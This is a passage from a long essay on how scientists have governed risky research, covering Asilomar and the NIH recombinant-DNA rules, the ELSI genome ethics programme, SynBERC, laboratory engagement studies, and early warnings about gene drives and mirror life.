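| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
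| Low | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria and vectors | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weak strains | Making a virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic |

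Biological and physical containment could partly replace each other. A researcher who could show that a strain died outside the laboratory might be allowed to work in a less elaborate one. The organisers judged some experiments too dangerous even for the highest level of containment, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous germs, copied toxin genes, or grew more than ten litres of bacteria that made something harmful. The conference kept these experiments on hold but allowed most other work to resume.

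The organisers admitted that they were largely guessing, because scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and less about whether added DNA would help or hinder their survival. The organisers asked for research on both questions, and noted that molecular biologists did not usually do such experiments and would need to work with specialists in infection.

### The guidelines and the polyoma tests

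The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the proposals as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They kept four levels of physical containment and added three levels of biological containment, based on the bacteria and vectors used. At the second biological level, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to preserve the added DNA under conditions meant to resemble the outside world. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so it could meet that standard even if about 10,000 of them preserved the DNA.

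The guidelines applied to anyone with NIH money, including most American biologists. A laboratory that ignored them to get ahead of its rivals could lose its funding, so they largely removed the competitive disadvantage that Tegmark worried about. Private companies were not bound by the guidelines but followed them anyway.

The most direct test of the original fear used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH put the virus's entire DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, then fed the living bacteria to mice or injected them. The mice did not become infected, as they should have if bacteria could pass on a tumour virus in this way. In parallel experiments, injected phages carrying two linked copies of the viral DNA did infect some mice, but far less readily than the virus itself.

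The group also tested viral DNA without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at infecting mice than whole virus. On average, injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was enough to infect a mouse, but mice that ate micrograms of the DNA stayed healthy. Swallowing the DNA was therefore at least about a thousand times safer than having it injected, and was also the more likely accident.

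The historian Susan Wright thinks the scientists designed the risk tests to reassure the public. Grist reports that she found a transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another conceded that using known disease germs would make more scientific sense but would look bad. Wright also says that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. Her claim about the journals seems too strong, since the NIH group published its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* in September 1979, but the transcript is more damaging. Putting a mouse virus in a weak strain of *E. coli* was a good test of Berg's abandoned experiment, but it could not show that every combination of genes and bacteria was safe.

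The NIH had begun to relax the rules before the polyoma results appeared in March 1979. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. By then researchers had made many recombinants without any sign of harm. The first major revision came in December 1978, and others followed about every three months for the next few years. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them.

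### Whether the scientists should have known

Katja Grace, who also assessed Szilárd's efforts, examined the episode in a second report for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). According to Grace, the scientists were worried about near-term dangers from experiments they could already do or were about to do. Baltimore told her that the participants had spent little time on anything five or more years away. She concluded that the dangers had been almost non-existent, and that laboratory safety improved anyway. Berg recalled that people used to handling germs had been appalled to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain, and that the guidelines made laboratories change such habits. MIRI notes that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

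Berg said that most of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody would put the risk at zero. Being wrong about the danger therefore doesn't make the scientists poor forecasters, and a small chance of an epidemic can justify a short delay. Watson came to see the whole exercise as a mistake. Berg thought 25 years later that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data.

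Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, had already argued for the safety of the research in a letter to Berg in September 1974. He wrote that bacteria in the gut must be picking up foreign DNA all the time, and that if such combinations had any advantage over ordinary bacteria, they would already be common. New ones from the laboratory should therefore die out, and only laboratory workers would be in danger. Davis was broadly right, but in 1974 biologists did not yet know how common these natural exchanges were. His argument also barely applies to microbes that people deliberately build to survive.

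Two British scientists presented experiments at Asilomar showing that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to take in such findings, and that similar reasoning persuaded the experts at Falmouth two years later. When one of the British scientists asked the people who wrote the strictest proposals which of them had experience handling epidemic germs, they had to admit that they had too little. The participants could perhaps have reached the right answer sooner if more people who understood epidemics had attended.

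The delay was moderate. The moratorium lasted seven months, but the strict rules that followed held up some work for longer, and Watson estimated that he lost a couple of years. Many laboratories also had to pay for safer rooms. Human trials of insulin made by recombinant bacteria began in 1980. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, though one Stanford biochemist warned in 1977 that supplies were running short. A similar delay to a medicine with no substitute would have done much more harm.

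The precautions might also have failed if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria could not make a nutrient they needed, so scientists expected them to starve in a sewer. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, later repeated some of these experiments and found that the bacteria could survive on nutrients that leaked from burst cells of ordinary *E. coli*.

Grace adds that the value of such precautions depends on the kind of harm. If a germ that causes stomach aches escapes once a month, rules that halve the chance of escape also halve the harm. If the germ would destroy civilisation, the same rules only delay the disaster by about a month. Asilomar's rules suited accidents that people could survive, and it is unclear whether the scientists would have stopped a whole field if the risk had looked much worse.

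### What the agenda left out

Baltimore announced on the first morning that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. On the third day an activist group, Science for the People, circulated an open letter signed by several molecular biologists. The letter argued that scientists should not decide these matters alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed it. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants had considered only experiments they themselves wanted to do, and had ignored what companies or others might do with the method.

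The organisers replied that they had three and a half days and an urgent question about public health. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1995 that it would have been "premature" to discuss uses that were "certainly not imminent". They felt they had no influence over germ warfare and no special authority on ethics. Berg and Baltimore also believed the conference had succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A similar attempt to settle the dispute over stem cells apparently failed because people disagreed about values rather than facts.

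This is a fair defence of keeping ethics off a short agenda, but a weaker defence of leaving out commerce. Eli Lilly, the largest maker of insulin, had sent someone to the conference, and its product was in trials five years later. The organisers did limit large cultures and ask for more research before anyone used the method on a large scale. The omission seems to have done little harm, because the companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily.

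Weapons were the more serious omission. One of the conference's own working groups thought military use might be the greatest danger and urged governments to ban it by treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to make more dangerous germs. Soviet biologists had attended Asilomar, and one of them spoke at the close of the meeting about an undivided scientific community. Discussing weapons there would probably not have stopped a secret programme, but Church thinks deliberate misuse was the risk the participants should have worried about.

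Leaving out the public caused trouble almost at once. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, banned some of the research and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress drafted bills, and opponents of the research went to court. Berg thought the scientists had earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch, and Congress never passed a law to control the research. But Fredrickson described about five years of recriminations before relations between scientists and the public recovered.

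### Later meetings on the same model

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. They divided the meeting into five themes and wrote a series of reports, whereas the 1975 meeting had produced a single set of rules. An organiser of one theme argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 meeting taught biologists to equate containment with safety. This does not work for engineered crops or for microbes meant to clean up pollution, because people release them on purpose. Participants also discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

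In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought more than 100 people to Pacific Grove, where Asilomar is, to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, explain that the centre modelled the meeting on the one in 1975. They want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on limits before armed forces come to depend on the technology. The centre then published seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks.

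This time weapons were the main subject, and the organisers plan to bring in more companies and countries at a second meeting in April 2027. The principles will be harder to enforce than the 1975 rules. In 1975 the people at the meeting could stop the experiments themselves, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the new process, but they compete with one another for customers and investors, and no single funder can make them comply. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about the risks of new technology, suspected that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would now be harder to reach in biology too, because the field is larger and more commercial.

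## Social research funded alongside genomics and synthetic biology

The organisers of Asilomar left the genetic engineering of people and most other ethical questions off their agenda. Thirteen years later, in October 1988, James Watson, who had come to see the pause on recombinant DNA as a mistake, offered public money for studying such questions. He was the first head of the NIH's part in the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. He told a reporter at a press conference that 3 to 5 per cent of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. *Self-critical federal science*, an account of the programme that followed, quotes him as saying, "We should devote real money to discussing these issues."

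### A fixed share of the budget

The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. The NIH gave it 3 per cent of its genome budget at first and 5 per cent from 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, set nothing aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then gave 3 per cent. In 1993 Congress required the NIH to spend at least 5 per cent, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

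Reserving a fixed share of funding for social research avoided Tegmark's bad equilibrium. No laboratory had to choose between sequencing DNA and studying the consequences, so none lost ground to a rival by studying them. The amount also grew automatically with spending on the science. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) reports that the NIH programme's budget rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18 million in 2013, by which time it had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects. The programme has spent about $20 million a year since, so the total has probably passed half a billion dollars.

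Much of the early money went to lawyers and philosophers writing about problems that had not yet arisen, such as altering the genes of future children. Historians studied eugenics, the movement that had led American states to sterilise people they considered unfit. Other grants dealt with tests that doctors could already offer, including one for cystic fibrosis, a serious lung disease. A healthy person can carry one faulty copy of the gene, and a child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease. In 1991 ELSI funded seven studies of how to offer carrier tests and brought the researchers together to compare results. Their findings went to an NIH conference in 1997, and two medical associations based their guidelines on the conference's recommendations. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen, who both used to direct the programme,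 call this the first time that ELSI research directly informed clinical policy.

Watson's motives for funding ELSI are in doubt. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as later saying, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired ELSI's advisory group, recalled him telling a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Even if he meant it, ELSI still received funding, and people he did not control decided how to use much of it.

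### The law against genetic discrimination

ELSI's supporters often cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) as one of its achievements. The Act forbids American health insurers and employers to use genetic information against people. An insurer may not charge a healthy woman more because she carries a gene variant that raises her risk of breast cancer, and her employer may not ask for the test result.

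The programme was working on genetic discrimination before Congress was. In January 1991 an ELSI workshop listed discrimination by insurers and employers among its four priorities. A task force on insurance then sent recommendations to the officials planning President Clinton's health reform. The reform failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing illness in someone who was still well. Representative Louise Slaughter had introduced the first bill against genetic discrimination in 1995. In *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, Slaughter (2013) described the thirteen years it took to pass one. The final bill passed unanimously in the Senate and by 414 to 1 in the House.

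Opinions differ on how much credit the programme deserves for GINA. Dolan and colleagues list the law among the programme's concrete results. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of the NIH that runs ELSI, is more cautious. Its *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) says only that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum". *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*, published by the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG), a professional body that lobbied for the law, credits lawmakers, patients and science advocacy groups, and does not single out research.

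The institute's wording seems about right. ELSI scholars named the problem early and spent years working out what a law should cover, but some states were already passing laws, and Congress might have acted anyway. The scholars also had powerful allies in geneticists, who wanted the law because people who feared for their jobs or insurance might refuse to take tests or join studies. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson in 1993, supported it throughout. GINA therefore shows that social research can help produce a law when scientists want it too, but it is weak evidence about what happens when they don't.

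Congress also acted unusually early. *The law of genetic privacy* points out that it passed GINA to prevent discrimination that people feared but had not documented well. Few people had had their genomes read by 2008, so insurers and employers had not yet built their business around the data, and the law disrupted them little. According to the Collingridge dilemma, this is how research alongside a technology should work. But lawmakers had few real cases to learn from. Roberts's *Preempting Discrimination* concludes that acting in advance may be both the law's greatest merit and its deepest flaw. GINA doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where companies have more reason to consider a customer's long-term health. GINA soon mattered less in health insurance, because from 2014 the Affordable Care Act stopped insurers from charging people more for being ill.

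### A programme without power over the science

ELSI funded research on the genome project but had no authority over it. Critics quickly noticed that its first list of topics left out whether the project deserved so much money. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a separate advisory commission, because the programme mainly supported academic research and had few ways to turn it into policy.

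The programme's advisory group clashed with Collins when it tried to do more than recommend grants. Early in 1996 he vetoed its plan for a collection of essays on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned as chair in February, complaining of interference with the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". Troy Duster, the sociologist who replaced Andrews for a time, thought it absurd to give 95 per cent to sequencing and 5 per cent to its social consequences, and raised the idea of an even split.

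A review that Collins and the Department of Energy commissioned that year concluded that the group's task was too broad for any one body. It recommended a new committee in the health department to make policy and a smaller one to oversee the grants. The remaining members resigned, and later advisory groups had a narrower role. Dolan and colleagues say one can read this as a way to get rid of an awkward group or to move policy work to people better placed to do it. Boyer and McEwen describe the review as routine planning, though they were on the institute's staff.

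Defenders of ELSI reply that it was never meant to govern. Eric Juengst, its first director, called it an "un-commission". A commission usually writes one report and disbands, whereas ELSI let any American scholar compete for a grant to study the science closely, year after year. Dolan and colleagues would prefer policy to come from outside the NIH, but they add that before ELSI there was almost no literature to base it on. They also think it would be a mistake to demand that each grant change a law.

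The programme sometimes changed the science. In 1995 it became clear that most of the DNA laboratories were about to sequence came from one person. The scientists saw no great problem, since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars objected that the name might become known, and that the donor's relatives would then share the risk of discrimination. Staff and scientists drew up new rules for recruiting donors and getting their consent. The rules improved consent but did less to broaden the mix of donors, and one anonymous man from Buffalo, New York, still supplied about 70 per cent of the finished sequence.

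Social scientists had more influence on the next large project, the International HapMap, which from 2002 compared genetic variation among groups in Africa, Asia and America. ELSI had already begun funding research on genetics and race, so anthropologists and historians were ready with advice when planning began. They helped choose the groups, insisted on precise names for them, and persuaded the project to consult each community before taking samples. This slowed the work and frustrated some geneticists. Boyer and McEwen think it also protected the project from the accusations of exploitation that had damaged an earlier one.

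They also write that the early research critics dismissed as speculative has often proved the most influential, which bears on Ord's argument about nearsightedness. Essays from the 1990s on altering human embryos, for example, seemed fanciful but became useful once scientists had a precise tool for editing genes. This is a fair point against waiting until a problem is close. But ELSI has funded hundreds of projects, so some would have turned out to be relevant by luck, and nobody has counted how many were not relevant.

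The 5 per cent rule protects ELSI's funding but not the institute that runs the programme. In NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), advisers report that the institute has lost its communications staff and cannot update its website. They urged the institute to tell researchers that it values their work and still has funds. The institute plans to renew its main ELSI grants with only minor changes, according to NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026).

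### The human practices team at SynBERC

HapMap suggested that social scientists have more influence when they work inside a project, but in 2023 still only $0.7 million of the $23.5 million set aside for ELSI went to research embedded in genomics projects. Synthetic biologists tried working much more closely with social scientists from the start.

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, opened in 2006 with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, directed it. Its members wanted to build organisms from standard genetic parts, much as an electrical engineer builds a circuit from components. Rabinow and Bennett recount that the NSF liked the proposal but would not fund the centre unless it included an "ethics" component. Keasling and his colleagues readily agreed.

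Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, and Gaymon Bennett took on that work. In their view, ELSI had left biologists to do the science and ethicists to consider the consequences afterwards, and they did not want to repeat it. They called their part "human practices", and it became one of the centre's main research divisions, alongside those for biological parts and devices. Biologists and anthropologists would decide together which problems mattered, including security and relations with industry, while the research was still taking shape. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that this required more than advising or overseeing the biologists. They wanted to ask both whether the work succeeded technically and whether it would help people live well.

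By 2011 the collaboration had broken down and Rabinow had lost the leadership of the division. He and Bennett described what happened in a book, *Designing Human Practices* (2012). In their account, the biologists were more indifferent than hostile. They accepted the idea of working together but gave it little time, and their careers did not depend on it. They mostly wanted help dealing with the public. Rabinow also complained that the centre's leaders did not take the danger of deliberate misuse seriously enough.

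The centre's leaders disputed this and thought that the anthropologists had not done the job. The leaders and the NSF's reviewers wanted practical results, such as safety and security guidance that a laboratory could follow, but got long theoretical papers in a vocabulary that few engineers could understand. Drew Endy, an engineer and one of the founders of synthetic biology, took over the division, which dropped the word "human" from its name. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC* (Palmer and Endy, 2013) describes the division's purpose as helping to "evaluate and guide best practices and policies", which is closer to what the centre's leaders had wanted.

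Both accounts may be true. If the biologists had nothing to gain from the conversations, they would have skipped them whatever the anthropologists wrote, and papers they could not use gave them another reason. In 1976 the NIH had made its grants conditional on specific containment rules, and biologists followed them. The NSF had the same power over SynBERC's funding, but used it only to require an ethics component that included social scientists, without specifying what the biologists had to do with the findings.

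Other social scientists had similar trouble. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* draws on more than 48 researcher-years of work with synthetic biologists and describes an everyday struggle to change how social scientists and synthetic biologists dealt with each other. One of its rules is to discuss openly the goals they do not share. Doing so at SynBERC might at least have revealed the disagreement in the first year.

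### Fisher's laboratory studies

SynBERC was a single case, and the people who judged it were parties to the dispute. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, tested a more modest arrangement in many laboratories. His work began in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. In 2003 Congress told the national nanotechnology programme to combine its technical work with research on social and environmental concerns, but few people knew how to do that in a laboratory.

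Arizona State had a centre devoted to real-time technology assessment, a method David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002. Researchers using it study how similar technologies turned out, track who is developing the new one, follow changes in public opinion, and discuss possible futures with scientists and citizens. They aim to give developers the results while it is still possible to change course, which is a direct response to the Collingridge dilemma. The method works only if developers listen, and Fisher wanted to know whether they would.

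Fisher began by spending almost three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He regularly asked researchers the same four questions about their decisions: what problem or opportunity they faced, what considerations mattered, what else they could do, and what might follow from each choice. A student choosing a solvent might name cost and purity. Fisher would ask what else was worth considering, and the student might then think about fumes or disposal. He expected people to notice first that they were making a choice, and in some cases to make a different one, but it was not his role to approve or forbid anything.

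From 2009 a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, repeated this in twenty laboratories in ten countries. Ten doctoral students each spent about twelve weeks in each of two laboratories, usually one at home and one abroad, to compare them. In at least some laboratories, the students met some researchers every week and, for comparison, interviewed a few others only at the beginning and end.

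Fisher and his colleagues reported that many researchers became more aware of the social side of their decisions, and that some altered experimental set-ups, considered less hazardous materials, or disposed of waste more carefully. Several researchers said the conversations had given them technical ideas. The visits do not seem to have slowed the research, although laboratory heads often fear that they will.

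These results show that such conversations are possible in many kinds of laboratory and that changes sometimes follow, but they are much weaker evidence that the conversations caused the changes. Graduate students regularly adjust their procedures anyway. If a typical student makes one such adjustment every three months, a visitor who stays three months will record about one per student without having caused any. A comparison group helps only if it is large enough and nobody chose its members for being less interested. The laboratories had agreed to take part, so they were probably more open to the idea than most. The visitors who tried to prompt changes also recorded them. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether a new habit lasted.

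The changes were also small. A safer solvent protects people in the lab, but the social effects of nanotechnology depend largely on which products companies sell and how people use them. Doctoral students have little influence over that, and a visitor to the lab has even less. Fisher's method could improve decisions that researchers were free to make, but it offered no way to challenge a project's purpose or stop it. This is probably part of the reason it avoided SynBERC's troubles.

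### Responsible innovation

The European Union adopted a broader version of these ideas, called responsible research and innovation. van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, summarise it as research guided by society's needs and values, in which researchers try to anticipate problems and respond to what they learn. *Adapt or perish?* traces the idea back through a 1994 European programme that partly copied ELSI. The EU made responsible innovation a theme of all its research funding under Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and assigned one part of the programme to promote it.

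In one Horizon 2020 call for proposals, EU officials asked researchers to weigh the precautionary principle against an "innovation principle", which puts possible benefits ahead of possible risks. The EU did not renew the part of Horizon 2020 that promoted responsible innovation when its next research programme began in 2021. Unlike ELSI, that part had no permanent legal minimum for its budget.

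## Early warnings about gene drives and mirror life

At SynBERC, social scientists joined a research programme that biologists had already planned. With gene drives and mirror life, biologists themselves warned of the dangers before anyone had built what worried them. A gene drive is a genetic change that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild species. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) proposed precautions for one kind of drive less than a year before other researchers reported building it. Mirror life doesn't exist yet, and the scientists who warned against it in 2024 thought it was at least ten years away.

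### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random, so a change on only one copy is inherited by about half of the offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The animal then has the drive on both chromosomes, so nearly all of its offspring inherit it.

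Suppose people release mosquitoes with the drive on both chromosomes until they make up 1 per cent of a population. Suppose also that the drive always copies itself and the mosquitoes mate at random. A young mosquito lacks the drive only if both parents lack it. If 99 per cent of one generation lack the drive, then 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, of the next generation will lack it, followed by 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, of the generation after that, and so on. The table compares this with an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms the mosquito.

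| Generation | Mosquitoes carrying an ordinary gene | Mosquitoes carrying a gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 2% | 28% |
| 7 | 2% | 72% |
| 9 | 2% | 99% |

The ordinary gene reaches 2 per cent of mosquitoes, because each released mosquito has two copies and its young have one each, and then stays level. The drive reaches almost every mosquito in nine generations, which can take less than a year. Real drives sometimes fail to copy themselves, and distance slows their spread.

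A drive can also spread even if it mildly harms its carriers, as Esvelt and colleagues point out. If carriers left a tenth fewer offspring, an ordinary gene would lose about a tenth of its carriers each generation, but the number carrying a rare drive would still multiply by about 1.8 (twice 0.9). Natural selection, which normally removes harmful genes, may therefore not remove a drive that people regret releasing.

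### Safeguards for gene drives

Austin Burt, an evolutionary geneticist in London, proposed this type of drive in 2003, according to Esvelt and colleagues. It stayed mostly theoretical because biologists had no easy way to aim the cut. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that they can aim at almost any stretch of DNA, made this much easier.

In a paper published on 17 July 2014, Kevin Esvelt and three co-authors suggested that gene drives might stop insects from spreading disease, reverse pesticide resistance in insects and weeds, and control invasive species. But they also thought that a drive was almost certain to cross national borders and could have unwanted ecological effects. They asked for a public discussion of each use and described ways to limit a drive's spread or reverse its changes, including a second drive that would overwrite the first. The second drive would also have to spread through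 the wild population, and it could correct the genes but not undo any harm the first drive had already done.

Three of the four authors had applied for a patent on the method they published. Szilárd had similarly patented the chain reaction, but he kept his patent secret.

In early 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a working CRISPR drive in fruit flies. Later that year they joined Esvelt, Burt and others in recommending that laboratories combine several kinds of barrier, such as working behind extra doors, choosing a place where an escaped animal would find no mates, and splitting the drive into two parts so that it could not spread by itself. In 2016 the US National Academies advised testing drives in stages and found too little evidence to support a release.

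Regulators moved more slowly. Esvelt and colleagues' manuscript had circulated on the website of the UN biodiversity convention. In 2018 the convention's member countries agreed, in a non-binding decision, that anyone planning a release should assess each case separately and, where appropriate, seek the consent of local and indigenous communities. In 2024 the NIH set a minimum level of containment for gene-drive research under the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

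The 2014 paper probably influenced these laboratory rules, since its authors helped write the first of them. It also came out a few months before the first experiments, so no company or government programme yet depended on an unsafe design. The reversal methods remain less certain. Researchers have overwritten one drive with another in the laboratory but have not tried this on a wild population.

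Esvelt also changed his mind about one of the uses he had suggested. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell, a New Zealand geneticist, warned against using a self-spreading drive to remove pests from an island, because the drive could spread to countries where the same species is native. If a government had acted on the 2014 proposal at once, it might have released a drive that Esvelt considered too dangerous by 2017.

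### The case against mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" parts and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce.

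In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argued that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

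The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Nobody has a mirror bacterium to study, so they had to infer its behaviour from ordinary bacteria and from experiments on single mirror molecules. Most of them had doubted at first that the danger was serious, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Their conclusion carries more weight because some of them were arguing against their own plans. The participants at Asilomar, by contrast, were looking for a way to resume their work.

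Adamala and colleagues also rejected Asilomar's approach of matching containment to risk. They wrote that even the most secure laboratories have accidents, and that someone could copy the work without the safeguards. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across every forest and ocean. Grace had raised a similar objection to relying on Asilomar's rules when a single escape would be catastrophic.

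The authors therefore recommended that nobody make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they are safe. They asked governments not to permit research with that goal, and funders to "make clear that they will not support such work". They also proposed controls on some of the later steps towards a mirror cell. They wanted no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine, and thought that most research on artificial cells should continue. Scientists could study how to detect or resist mirror bacteria, as long as they did not build any.

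This comes close to the demand for guarantees that Wildavsky attacked. Adamala and colleagues in effect answered his objection by arguing that the world would lose little by never making mirror bacteria, because chemists can produce the useful molecules in other ways. If they are right, we would lose far less from this restriction than from most, although nobody can be sure what uses biologists would have found.

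Banning mirror organisms early would also cost less. No industry sells them, so a government would not have to close factories or compensate owners. The paper estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of its authors later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*.

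### Responses in 2025 and 2026

Several of the authors helped plan meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). They wanted other scientists to examine their findings and discuss what to do.

Official bodies took up the subject in 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that self-reproducing mirror cells could, in some scenarios, have catastrophic effects, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. The World Health Organization estimated that such cells were at least about ten years away. In July the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Another conference on the subject met in Singapore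 on 28 September.

British government science advisers found the case less clear, noting that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would also start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. In June 2026, HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* described the subject as one that divides scientists and quoted John Glass, one of the 38 authors, as saying that absolute biological containment does not exist.

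These doubts are about how likely a catastrophe is. A person can think the bacteria would probably be feeble, in which case a ban would make biologists give up a scientific achievement for nothing, and still want to avoid the risk of robust bacteria that nobody could take back. The Asilomar scientists reasoned the same way about a danger that proved almost non-existent, but their pause in experiments lasted seven months, whereas a ban on mirror life could last indefinitely.

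A chemist might object that the proposals are too broad, because the early steps towards a mirror cell overlap with work on medicines. A rule that stops people well short of making a mirror cell could also stop some useful research. Applying the rule only to the final step would spare that research, but a determined group might by then have very little left to do. Adamala and colleagues tried to address this by exempting most current work and asking for regular reviews, but left others to settle the exact boundary.

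The nearsightedness Ord described is another reason to doubt advice about a mirror organism that may be 30 years away. Nobody can say yet which method a laboratory would use to make one, so detailed rules written today may not fit. But the main recommendation, that people give up the goal of making one, does not depend on the method. It is closer to what Ord called course setting, because people can drop a goal most easily before they have built careers on it.

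The request to funders had not become a general rule by autumn 2026. According to kz24.news, *The Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to fund the creation of mirror organisms. It also called on governments to monitor orders for unusual ingredients and to limit AI systems that could assist the work.

### Whether to publish a danger

Describing a danger in advance may give the idea to someone who wants to cause it. This problem is worse in biology than in most fields. Someone who reads about a weak point in a reactor still needs a reactor to exploit it, but one laboratory may be enough to make a dangerous organism, which can then copy itself.

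Esvelt had to decide whether to speak publicly about gene drives, and again about mirror life. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, he said he "would still have preferred not to tell the world" about mirror life, because too many people thought it was an awesome idea. He agreed that making it would be a remarkable achievement, which was part of the problem because scientists might try it out of curiosity.

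He nevertheless signed the warning. Some well-meaning researchers had already begun early work towards mirror organisms, and would probably have carried on if Esvelt and his colleagues had kept quiet. The first builders were likely to be well-funded scientists with good intentions, who might stop if someone explained the risk. A terrorist who read the same article could not do much with it for years, because the work needed so much money and skill.

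Secrecy would also have made the analysis worse. Esvelt said that it took people from fields as different as ecology and biochemistry to recognise the danger. A small group working in secret could easily have missed a flaw in the argument, or missed the danger altogether. The British advisers could raise their doubts only because they had access to the analysis.

The tradeoff was different for gene drives because many laboratories already had the tools in 2014, and Gantz and Bier built their drive within months. Keeping the idea secret would at best have delayed others a little. Publishing let Esvelt and his colleagues describe the safeguards at the same time as the method, though it also made more people aware of the method.

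Szilárd's plan for secrecy in 1939 needed only a few laboratories to cooperate, whereas the mirror-life warning needed thousands of biologists and many funders to avoid the same goal, so it could hardly leave that goal unnamed.

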